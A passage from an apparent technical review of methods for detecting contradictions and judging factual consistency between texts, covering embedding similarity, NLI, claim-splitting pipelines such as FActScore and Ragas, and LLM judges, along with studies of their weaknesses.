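Krishnappa and colleagues conclude from the cosines and the low word overlap that the models preserved the meaning of the references while paraphrasing them. Their NLI results make this hard to believe, since a paraphrase would be entailed, and so do their examples. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, Gemma named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference mentions the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, but not Earhart, and the cosine was still 99.52%. Another answer that only listed common office words scored 97.95%.

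The most likely explanation is that this encoder gives almost any two English texts a cosine near 1. RoBERTa wasn't originally trained to give different texts distant embeddings. The study has no baseline comparing each answer with the reference for a different question, which would have shown how much of the 99% was due to the encoder.

The neutral labels are more plausible because many of the questions ask for opinions, so two good answers need not agree. The references also describe the discussion ("replies highlighted varied preferences"), and a direct answer rarely follows from such a description. Nobody labelled the pairs by hand, however, so we can't confirm that the NLI model was accurate. The study is therefore good evidence that texts with different content can have very high cosine similarity, but weak evidence about anything else.

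The other study, Williams's *Faithful by Design* (2026), includes human ratings. Williams had three language models summarize the record of each of 200 completed clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, which gave 1,800 summaries. A small NLI model used the whole trial record as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis, and the score was the average entailment probability. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 to 3 (best).

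The rank correlation between the NLI score and the combined ratings was 0.304. With only 51 summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true correlation could be moderate or close to zero. Even if it is 0.304, the score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the rankings. The score might be good enough to detect a difference between two large groups of summaries, but not to identify which individual summaries are faithful.

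Ratings were worst for unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and the correlation on that aspect was −0.06. Williams's explanation is that a plausible invention can receive a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. But a claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts is neutral by definition, and an accurate NLI model would give it low entailment. The setup is more likely at fault. The model read entire trial records, the arrangement that failed before SummaC, and its average entailment scores for the three language models were only 0.16 to 0.25. If supported sentences scored almost as low as invented ones, the average could not separate them.

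Williams also calculated the average contradiction probability. Its correlation with the combined ratings was weaker, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.48. Its correlation with the ratings for selective reporting was the strongest single result in the study, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.66. Williams takes this as a sign that the contradiction probability detects one-sided summaries. But high ratings mean good summaries, so unless Williams reversed one of the scales first, a positive correlation would mean that summaries with more apparent contradictions tended to be more balanced. A balanced summary reports failures and side effects as well as benefits, often with words such as "not" and "although", which NLI models tend to mistake for signs of contradiction.

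## Splitting texts into claims and comparing them one by one

Hobbs and Hinson's system caught more errors when it checked summaries one sentence at a time, but a sentence can still be too large to check as a whole. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A claim-extraction pipeline therefore splits sentences into claims and checks each one separately.

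### How a pipeline works

Suppose an evaluator wants to check the sentence "The trial enrolled 1,200 patients, and the drug cut their deaths by 12%" against the trial report. A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. Split the text. A language model lists two claims: "The trial enrolled 1,200 patients" and "The drug cut their deaths by 12%".
2. Make each claim readable alone. The second claim no longer shows whose deaths it means, so the model replaces "their deaths" with "deaths among the trial's patients".
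3. Find the matching evidence. A search, often by embedding similarity, picks out the passages of the report that concern the same fact.
4. Give a verdict. An NLI model or an LLM judge decides whether those passages support the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score or a label for the whole text.

For claims about numbers, a program can do the arithmetic in the fourth step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that translates financial claims into constraints for a logic solver. The system accepted none of 600 false claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92.

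The rule in the fifth step determines how much one false claim affects the result. An average can hide a false claim, as with SummaC's sentence scores. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) instead uses the harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any score is very low. For the earlier ten-sentence summary with one false sentence, the harmonic mean is 0.34, below the paper's cut-off of 0.5, while the average is 0.86.

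*FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) replaces the verdict with cosine similarity. GPT-4 reduces product reviews to pairs such as (car, slow), turning "not fast at all" into "slow", and an encoder then compares the pairs. On a few made-up sentences, this method scored matching claims higher than conflicting ones, while BERTScore sometimes did the reverse. Much of the improvement probably comes from GPT-4's removal of negations and extra wording before the comparison. The encoder would still have to distinguish "12%" from "21%", which encoders do badly.

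### FActScore

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant, and where two people labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88 to 96% of them. The score of a text y is

f(y) = number of claims in y that the source supports / number of claims in y

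A system's FActScore is the average share of claims in each answer that a knowledge source supports, leaving out questions the system declines to answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong award lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. The score also isn't affected by what a text leaves out. If the drug-trial report is the source, the version without the side effects scores 2/2, the same as a perfect paraphrase.

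Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions. The best came within two percentage points of the human result for a system's average score, but wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. One of the simpler versions was off by 0.1 points for PerplexityAI and by 17.1 points for ChatGPT. Anyone who needs to know which claims are false should therefore check individual verdicts too.

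"Not supported" also doesn't mean "contradicted". Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. For another seven, the evidence was mostly that Wikipedia didn't mention something, such as a film that an actress had supposedly appeared in but that was missing from her page. Min and colleagues call these contradictions too, but most would be neutral under the NLI definitions. The other ten included subjective statements and annotation mistakes.

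### Precision and recall on the drug trial

Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, the documentation for a metric in an evaluation toolkit, describes a comparison that also accounts for omissions. A language model splits both the response and the reference into claims, and the metric counts three things:

- TP, the claims in the response that are present in the reference
- FP, the claims in the response that are absent from the reference
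- FN, the claims in the reference that are absent from the response

It then calculates precision = TP/(TP + FP), recall = TP/(TP + FN), and F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

The trial report has three claims: the number of patients, the fall in deaths and the number of serious side effects. In the table below, the report is the reference and every verdict is assumed to be right. The last row is a new variant, which replaces the sentence about deaths with "The trial ran for two years."

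| Variant | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed number | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Omission | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Added claim | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Emphasis change | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaced claim | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This method improves on cosine similarity. The paraphrase gets a perfect score however much it rewords the report, an omission lowers only recall, and an added claim lowers only precision. The emphasis change also gets a perfect score, because the order of true statements does not affect the counts.

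F1 alone loses much of this information. A summary that kept only the number of patients would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, giving an F1 of 0.5, lower than the 0.67 for the version with the false figure. In Ragas' own example, the reference gives the Eiffel Tower's location and height, and the response gives only the location. The response is accurate, but its F1 is 0.67, the same as the summary with the false figure. F1 is the default, so an evaluator who wants to separate errors from omissions needs to select precision and recall.

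Even precision and recall can't distinguish the changed number from the replaced claim, because in both cases the variant leaves out one of the report's claims and adds one that isn't in the report. But only the changed number contradicts the report. The variant with the replaced claim could be an accurate account of the same trial that mentions its length instead of its effect on deaths.

Distinguishing the version with the changed number from the version with the replaced claim requires a third verdict, "contradicted". The first then has two supported claims and one contradicted claim, and the second has two supported and one neutral. Some pipelines already collect this information but discard it. The one in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, but counts only the supported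 ones towards its score.

*CREDENCE* (2026) describes a rule that keeps the distinction. A text counts as refuted if the evidence refutes any of its claims, as uncertain if no claim is refuted but at least one is uncertain, and as supported otherwise. Elsewhere, though, the paper says the majority verdict decides. Two true claims would then outvote a false one, which is the mistake that splitting is supposed to prevent.

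### Answers with more and more errors

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether pipelines or LLM judges respond better to increasing numbers of errors. Their 2026 paper extends a 2025 workshop paper and reports the same experiments. They took 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, with reference answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia, and made five versions of each answer.

A language model first paraphrased the answer to make A0. A program marked factual phrases, such as dates and quantities, and excluded any that shared words with the question. The language model ranked the remaining phrases by importance, and the program divided the top 80% into four groups that each mixed more and less important phrases. The language model then falsified one group at a time, so A1 contained one group of errors and A4 contained all four. In an answer about American independence, A1 changes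 the Declaration's date from July 4 to August 5, and by A4 the colonies have escaped Spanish rather than British rule.

To check the method, an expert wrote corrupted answers to 20 questions, and two evaluators compared them with the machine's without knowing which were which. They mostly found no clear difference in quality.

The main measure was the Kendall correlation, which is computed from pairs of answers and is −1 if the answer with more errors always has the lower score. The Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between errors and scores is to a straight line.

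| Method | Language model | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.70 | −0.62 |
| LLM judge | Qwen2.5, 7B | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3, 4B | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4, 14B | −0.81 | −0.74 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| Ragas pipeline | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Pipeline with an NLI model for verdicts | Gemma 3, 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |
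| Pipeline with an NLI model for verdicts | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that pipelines are significantly better than judges at detecting factual errors. Llama 3.3 provides the fairest comparison because it appears in both groups. It scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the texts and an NLI model gave the verdicts, so better language models in the pipelines aren't the only reason for the gap.

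However, the result may not apply to current judges. The six in the study were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. They also had to give whole-number grades from 1 to 5, which makes ties likely. A judge that graded the five answers 5, 2, 2, 2 and 1 would never rank a worse answer above a better one, but its Kendall correlation would be −0.84 with the usual correction for ties and −0.70 without it, rather than −1. Nearly all the judges' results fall between −0.70 and −0.84. Pipeline scores can take many more values, so they tie less often.

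The definition of severity also favours pipelines, because an answer's level depends on how many of its facts the language model changed, which is roughly what a pipeline counts. The Ragas score fell from 1 at A0 to about 0.2 at A4, and Gharsallah and colleagues point out that this matches the 20% of facts left unchanged. But a judge may reasonably give some facts more weight than others. In an answer about who breaks ties in the US Senate, A1 to A3 cite the wrong part of the Constitution and get several details wrong, but all three still name the vice president. A judge could defensibly give these three answers the same grade, but that would lower its correlation with the severity levels.

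The study's most serious gap for telling contradiction from paraphrase is that it has no control for edits that preserve the facts. Each step replaces more of A0's words, so lexical overlap with A0 falls as the errors increase. A program that only counted shared words would probably also score close to −1. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that they tested sensitivity to errors but not robustness to harmless changes, and they suggest such a control as the next step. To be convincing, it would need accurate answers reworded as heavily as A4. The study shows that pipeline scores fall steadily as errors accumulate, but not that they stay high when only the wording changes.

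### Errors that extraction introduces

The scores in the drug trial example assume a perfect list of claims. In practice, the language model that writes the list can omit facts or change their meaning, and the later steps usually can't detect these errors.

A common extraction error is dropping a qualifier. Suppose one text says a drug cut deaths by 12% among patients over 65, and another says it cut deaths by 5% overall. Both can be true, but if the extractor shortens the first to "The drug cut deaths by 12%", an accurate NLI model will report a contradiction.

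*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An extractor that produces very short claims reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a source that includes the overseas departments would contradict. If an extractor keeps the sentence whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim false. TriQua stores the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers of the main claim and scores each part, so a wrong year would make only one of the three parts false. This brought scores for biographies only slightly closer to human scores. The average error with the main model was 0.082, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for the two older methods.

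Splitting can also remove the connection between facts. The sentence "The drug cut deaths because it lowered blood pressure" becomes "The drug cut deaths" and "The drug lowered blood pressure". If a source reports both effects but denies that one caused the other, it supports both claims but contradicts the original sentence. *SoK* found no criterion in the work it surveyed that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even a split that preserved truth could lose what the original wording implied.

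Hu and colleagues looked at texts that a checker had judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly after they were split into claims. They found missing context, vague references, needless fragments and altered meanings. From a passage about a Russian fighter jet, one extractor produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what it is a factor in. Another extractor omitted the passage's statements about these factors. When they had a language model look for such errors and revise the claims, balanced accuracy on one set of ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

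Missing claims are a particular danger because a pipeline can't find a contradiction in a claim it never extracted. *Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from scientific peer reviews, reports an F1 of 0.707 for the small model Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.895 for o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. The claims Qwen3-4B extracted were mostly sound, with a precision of 0.889, but it missed many others. *Peerify* used it anyway because the stronger models were too expensive for so many texts.

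The size of the claims affects the score even when there are no mistakes. If the extractor splits "The drug cut deaths by 21%" into "The drug cut deaths" and "The fall in deaths was 21%", the version with the changed number has three true claims and one false one. Its precision rises from 2/3 to 3/4, although the text is the same. Recall also depends on whether the two texts are split equally finely, because TP counts claims in the response while FN counts claims in the reference. If the extractor made four claims out of the two facts in the shortened report but left the original at three, recall would rise from 2/3 to 4/5.

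Extractors can produce very different numbers of claims from the same text. The three methods that Liu and colleagues compared produced 5,198, 10,686 and 10,032 claims from the same 200 GPT-4 answers. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more. Ragas has settings for how finely to split a text and how much of it to cover. With low coverage, the claims from its example sentence about Marie Curie omit her nationality, so a comparison would miss an error about it. Scores from different extractors or settings are therefore not comparable.

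### When splitting helps

Splitting makes each judgment easier but adds chances for error. In a simple model from Hu and colleagues, a checker's final accuracy is its accuracy on the texts it receives multiplied by the share of cases that earlier errors have not spoiled. Suppose that splitting raises the checker's accuracy from 80% to 88% but also raises the share of spoiled cases from 5% to 15%. Final accuracy then falls slightly, from 76% (0.80 × 0.95) to 75% (0.88 × 0.85).

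They measured the effect with three ways of splitting texts. The figures are balanced accuracy:

| Texts | Checker | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2–56.9% |
| Statements from Wikipedia | MiniCheck, 7B version | 80.0% | 71.1–76.8% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck, 7B version | 56.8% | 56.3–59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9–67.3% |

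Splitting did the most harm where the checker was already accurate. On the Wikipedia statements, it lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by three to nine points, while two of the three splitting methods helped the much weaker AlignScore. Splitting helped MiniCheck slightly when the researchers added the preceding sentences to each statement, but accuracy was then only about 56% with or without splitting. In another experiment with texts of one to nine sentences, results were best when a text was split into no more claims than it had sentences.

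Other studies with capable checkers found little or no benefit from splitting. In *MiniCheck*, it made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models on short statements that came with evidence. The largest model had an F1 of 86.2% when it judged each statement whole and 81.1 to 85.9% with the three splitting methods. Splitting lowered the score mainly because the model rejected more supported statements, since one failed claim could cause it to reject the whole statement. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that breaking numerical statements into yes-or-no questions also lowered performance, because some questions led the model away from the central facts.

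Splitting statements into fixed parts can greatly reduce accuracy. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had models with 4 to 9 billion parameters divide statements into who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a collection of short statements to check against Wikipedia, one model's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the evidence again against the full statement raised it to 78.7%. Across all the tests where splitting had reduced accuracy, this second check recovered about half the loss.

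Dey and Collomosse also describe a "patchwork" error, in which different documents support different parts of a statement but don't describe the same event. One report might describe a trial with 1,200 patients, and another might describe a trial in which a drug cut deaths by 12%. A pipeline that searches both would find support for each claim, even if no single trial had both features.

Two studies are more favourable to splitting. In one, *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that each checker was most confident with claims of a particular size. One 7-billion-parameter model did best with two facts per claim rather than one. They trained a small network to decide when to stop splitting, and accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points over fixed methods. All their checkers were small, so the result is consistent with the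 finding that splitting mainly helps weak checkers.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 compound statements from Twitter rumours into 1,169 claims. Annotators judged each claim and marked the evidence for it. When a language model received the claims with this evidence and the annotators' verdicts, its F1 for the compound statements rose from 0.564 to 0.627. The gain depended on the verdicts, since F1 was only 0.549 with the matched evidence alone. F1 was 0.434 in the most realistic setup, where a model predicted the verdicts and every claim came with all the evidence for the full statement. The gain of 0.063 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an automatic pipeline would achieve.

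Leaving texts whole is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system repeatedly accepted compound statements when the evidence supported only part of them. Splitting also shows which fact is wrong, which a single label for the whole text can't do. Most of these studies measure only whether a checker can distinguish supported statements from unsupported ones, so they don't show how well splitting separates contradictions from additions. To separate those, a sensible procedure is to split long texts, keep "contradicted" as its own verdict, and recheck each apparent contradiction alongside the original sentences.

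## Asking an LLM to judge

Instead of building a pipeline, an evaluator can give a large language model both texts and a question about them. This takes no training and very little code, and the evaluator can ask anything they can put into words. The wording matters a great deal, though, and evaluators often ask for a similarity score when they want to know whether the texts contradict each other.

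### A similarity score or a contradiction verdict

A prompt for a similarity score might read:

> Score from 0 to 100 how similar these two texts are in meaning. Ignore differences in wording. Reply with the number only.

A prompt for contradictions might read:

> Both texts describe the same trial. List every pair of statements, one from each text, that cannot both be true. Quote the exact words. Do not list facts that appear in only one text. If there are no contradictions, reply "none".

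If the evaluator compares the trial report with the version that changes 12% to 21%, a good answer to the second prompt quotes "cut deaths by 12%" and "cut deaths by 21%". A program can confirm that each quotation occurs in its text, and a person can easily see that the two quotations conflict. The evaluator can also count the conflicts across many texts to get an error rate.

The first prompt might produce a score of 85, but a summary that leaves out the side effects could also get 85. The prompt doesn't specify how much a wrong figure should lower the score compared with a missing one. A similarity score works better for questions of degree, such as which of several drafts is closest to the original, or how far a set of rewrites has drifted on average. Even then, every pair has to be scored with the same judge and prompt.

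The instruction to ignore facts that appear in only one text is also important. Many prompts ask for "hallucinations", which usually means anything the source doesn't support, so the answer mixes contradictions with additions. An evaluator who wants both can ask for two separate lists. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) similarly scores answers to questions about images separately for covering the essential facts and for avoiding contradictions. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 3 Pro at avoiding contradictions (64.7% against 57.3%) but worse on coverage (59.9% against 68.4%).

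### How seven judges score one altered sentence

Aksoy and colleagues tested the first kind of prompt on seven judges: GPT-4o, three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude 5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 4. A program altered a sentence from the middle of a Wikipedia article by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place, language or date with another from the same article. They then added up to nine sentences before it and up to nine after it, either from the same article or from a random one.

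The judge compared each altered document with a copy that had the original sentence. The judge's instructions were to score each pair from 0 to 100 based on underlying ideas rather than wording. They described four score bands, from fundamentally different subjects or ideas at the bottom to the same core idea and information at the top. The design had 4,200 combinations of judge, alteration, context and position, with at least 100 document pairs for each.

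All seven judges gave the lowest average score to negation, the next lowest to replaced names, and the highest to swaps between "and" and "or". This order is reasonable because a negated sentence asserts the opposite of the original, while changing "and" to "or" often produces a weaker statement that the original entails.

But the judges used the scale very differently. With the original context, the score gap between negation and the "and"/"or" swap was 37 points for GPT-4o but only 5 to 6 points for the GPT-5.6 models. When the document was a single sentence, the average score for that sentence and its negation ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt allows either score, since the two sentences have the same subject but make opposite claims.

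In longer documents, one altered sentence can have almost no effect on the score. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. A filter that accepted scores of 90 or above would therefore let through nearly all of these contradictions with Sol as the judge, but reject most of them with GPT-4o.

Sol's scoring here is defensible given the prompt. If one altered sentence lowered the score by exactly its share of the document, a 19-sentence document would score about 95. The top band also requires the same core idea, which usually survives when one sentence in 19 is wrong. Someone looking for contradictions would need a prompt that asks a different question.

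The scores also depended on the alteration's position and the surrounding text. GPT-4o and Gemma gave scores up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower when the alteration came in the first half of the document, while the other judges' scores differed by about one point at most. Surrounding the altered sentence with text from an unrelated article raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences give the altered one more to contradict. Alternatively, the judges may give less weight to a change in an off-topic sentence, such as one about an airport in an article about a film.

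Individual scores were also noisy. When a judge scored the same pair of single sentences twice, the two scores matched exactly in only 19 to 70% of cases, depending on the judge. The average difference was between 2.5 and 10.8 points, so a gap of a few points between two pairs means little.

The study included no paraphrases, which is its biggest limitation for telling contradiction from paraphrase. Every pair was either identical or differed by one alteration, so we don't know whether these judges would score a contradiction below a thorough but accurate rewrite. The negated sentences also always contained an added "not", and that word could partly explain the low scores. Dates were the only figures the study changed.

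### Changing the definition of similarity

Aksoy and colleagues also gave Gemma three other prompts, using the same documents. When they removed the four bands and kept only the definition of similarity, the average score for negated documents rose from 81 to 91, and the penalty for early negations fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. Evidently, some of the behavior that seemed to be Gemma's own came from the scoring instructions.

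Another prompt used a six-level scale from a standard sentence-similarity benchmark, which measures equivalence rather than a shared topic. The average for negated documents fell to 64, and nearly half of them scored 66, the top of the level for documents that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. A scale that mentions equivalence and important differences therefore seems better at exposing contradictions, though the researchers tested it only with Gemma. Gemma still put 75% of the "and"/"or" swaps in the highest level, complete equivalence.

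The last prompt tried to make the comparison more objective. Gemma extracted triples from each document separately, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the drug; cut; deaths). A program then compared the two sets of triples, A and B:

score = 100 × (number of triples in both A and B) / (number of triples in A or B)

The researchers checked all four prompts by comparing documents with themselves. Identical documents scored 100 more than 99% of the time with three of the prompts. With the fourth, the triples prompt, they averaged 58, and more than a third scored below 50.

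The formula was fine, but Gemma often extracted different triples from the same text. For one sentence about a ship's christening, it used "the half-built sloop" as the subject of a triple in one run and "Stork", the ship's name, in the other. The program required exact matches, so the sentence scored 33 against itself. Two runs that each produced two triples and had one in common would give that score, because one of the three different triples would match.

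Longer documents offer more chances for a mismatch, and the average score for identical documents fell from 71 for those of up to three sentences to 53 for those of 14 or more. An altered document scored higher than an identical one of the same length 37 to 41% of the time, compared with 50% if the score were unrelated to the alteration. More lenient matching might fix much of this. An evaluator can check for the problem before relying on any such method, including a claim-extraction pipeline, by comparing a few documents with themselves.

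### Corrections and harmless edits

An LLM judge can also grade a summary's faithfulness to its source. Ramprasad and Wallace compared one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, with five specialized checkers: SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval and QuestEval. UniEval turns evaluation into yes-or-no questions, while QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary and the source.

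They used summaries with factual errors, along with versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 make harmless edits, such as paraphrasing or simplifying a summary without changing its facts. A good checker should score the corrected version higher, and its score should barely change after the harmless edits.

GPT-4o-mini came closest to responding to corrections but not to harmless edits. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections, and several of the other checkers reacted at least as strongly to some harmless edits as to corrections. Every checker except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini scored a faulty summary much higher when the researchers added a random sentence from the source. The added sentence was accurate but left the error in place, and it often raised the score as much as a real correction did.

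MiniCheck and UniEval also often gave a summary a lower score when it was reworded with a negation that left its meaning unchanged. For example, one summary said that someone mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said that the person did not realize it was not on that day. GPT-4o-mini was also sensitive to these edits, but less so. GPT-4 made the edits and may have introduced a few errors, so some of the lower scores may have been justified.

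Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores without adding any facts. They looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and settled on the phrase "the document discusses". Replacing a whole summary with this phrase raised the average score by more than 0.2 with SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding it to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors did. In one example, which they picked because the change was large, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

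A developer who tuned a summarizer to score well on one of these checkers could therefore raise the score with empty phrases. Such phrases barely changed GPT-4o-mini's judgments. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and we would need a new test to see if current judges are as steady. That test would be easy to run with a few dozen corrected summaries.

### Sources that conflict with what the model learned

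Facts that a language model learned in training can influence its verdict, even when the prompt tells it to use only the source. For example, if the source says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a summary that correctly places it in Paris is unfaithful to the source, but the model may still judge it faithful.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia and altered versions of them, each paired with a source document that supported it. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source agreed with common knowledge, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted common knowledge and the unsupported summary was true. Reversals were still rare, but the average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed, which would cause more errors at a fixed cut-off.

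The closest test of newer judges comes from question answering. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. It then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement could be another goalkeeper or a random person from the dataset. The judge should then accept candidates that match the new reference and reject those that name Buffon.

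The random replacements caused the most trouble on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with a random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Accuracy dropped most when the candidate matched the new reference, because judges rejected answers that agreed with it. The problem nearly disappeared when the new reference was the answer the judge would have given itself. It was worse when the new reference named a famous person, and milder for facts that change quickly. These results fit the explanation that the judges relied on what they had learned in training.

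Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o in only some cases. On SciQ with random replacements, a more direct instruction reduced its loss of accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss on all four datasets.

This weakness looks much less serious in newer judges that reason before answering, at least when they judge short answers. Lee and colleagues describe it as a fundamental limitation that larger models don't remove, but in their own results GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of eight tests. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also lost far less than the standard version. Summaries could be harder to judge, because the conflicting fact may be one detail among many.

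The model has probably learned nothing that could interfere with judging a report on a new drug. Interference is more likely when a source corrects a well-known result, describes a fictional world or contains a common myth. An evaluator with such sources can change a few familiar facts in them and check that the judge's verdicts are based on the altered text.

### Rewording the instructions

Two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword published judging prompts four times each. They ran the original and reworded versions with five judges: GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. They kept the randomness setting close to zero so that differences would come from the wording.

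Scores from five runs of the same prompt agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings of the prompt, agreement depended on the task, though both tasks used a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement on groundedness (whether the evidence supports an answer) averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Agreement on how much content two texts share averaged only 0.39. This is another reason to ask whether one text supports another rather than how similar they are, although the two tasks used different texts.

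Some of the variation may have been legitimate, because a few rewordings may have changed the request slightly. Annotators rated how fully the reworded prompts asked for the same task, and the average score was 76 out of 100.

Prompt wording also affected which model appeared best. The researchers used the five prompts to rank four models by the correctness of their answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Models changed position in 43% of the comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. With only 100 answers per test, models of similar quality could easily switch ranks. On one of the dialogue tasks, the ranking did not change between prompts.

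Combining scores from several wordings of the prompt makes them more reliable. On the dataset for shared content, the original prompt's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.42, and the average over all five prompts correlated at 0.54. Subasic and colleagues recommend a stricter rule that keeps a score only if more than half of the prompts agree on it, which raised the correlation to 0.63.

That improvement comes partly from leaving out difficult cases, since more than 40% of items on the graded scales had no such majority. Using the average for those items instead of dropping them gave worse results than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. Averaging is therefore safer if every text needs a score, while the strict rule is more useful for deciding which texts a person should check.

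### What judges register but do not report

An LLM judge's score can be wrong because the model did not detect a problem, or because the score does not reflect information the model encoded. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for the second kind of failure. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the SummEval news summaries and recorded each model's internal state just before it gave its score.

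They used a sparse autoencoder to convert each state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each criterion, they selected between 42 and 87 features that were active more often on good summaries than on bad ones, or the reverse. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the experts' ratings from those features. They trained it on 1,280 summaries, and the table gives agreement with the experts on the other 320, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

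| Criterion | Gemma 3: reported score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: reported score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes did better than the reported scores in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency, the criterion that matters most here because it is about whether a summary contradicts its source. Qwen 3.5's probe did much better than its reported score on that criterion.

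The prompt may partly explain the large difference for fluency. It included an instruction to look for formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case, so the judge may have given lower scores to text that the experts considered fluent. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings, which the judges were not given. When Haldar and colleagues fitted a classifier to the judges' reported output in the same way, agreement improved but remained below that of the probes.

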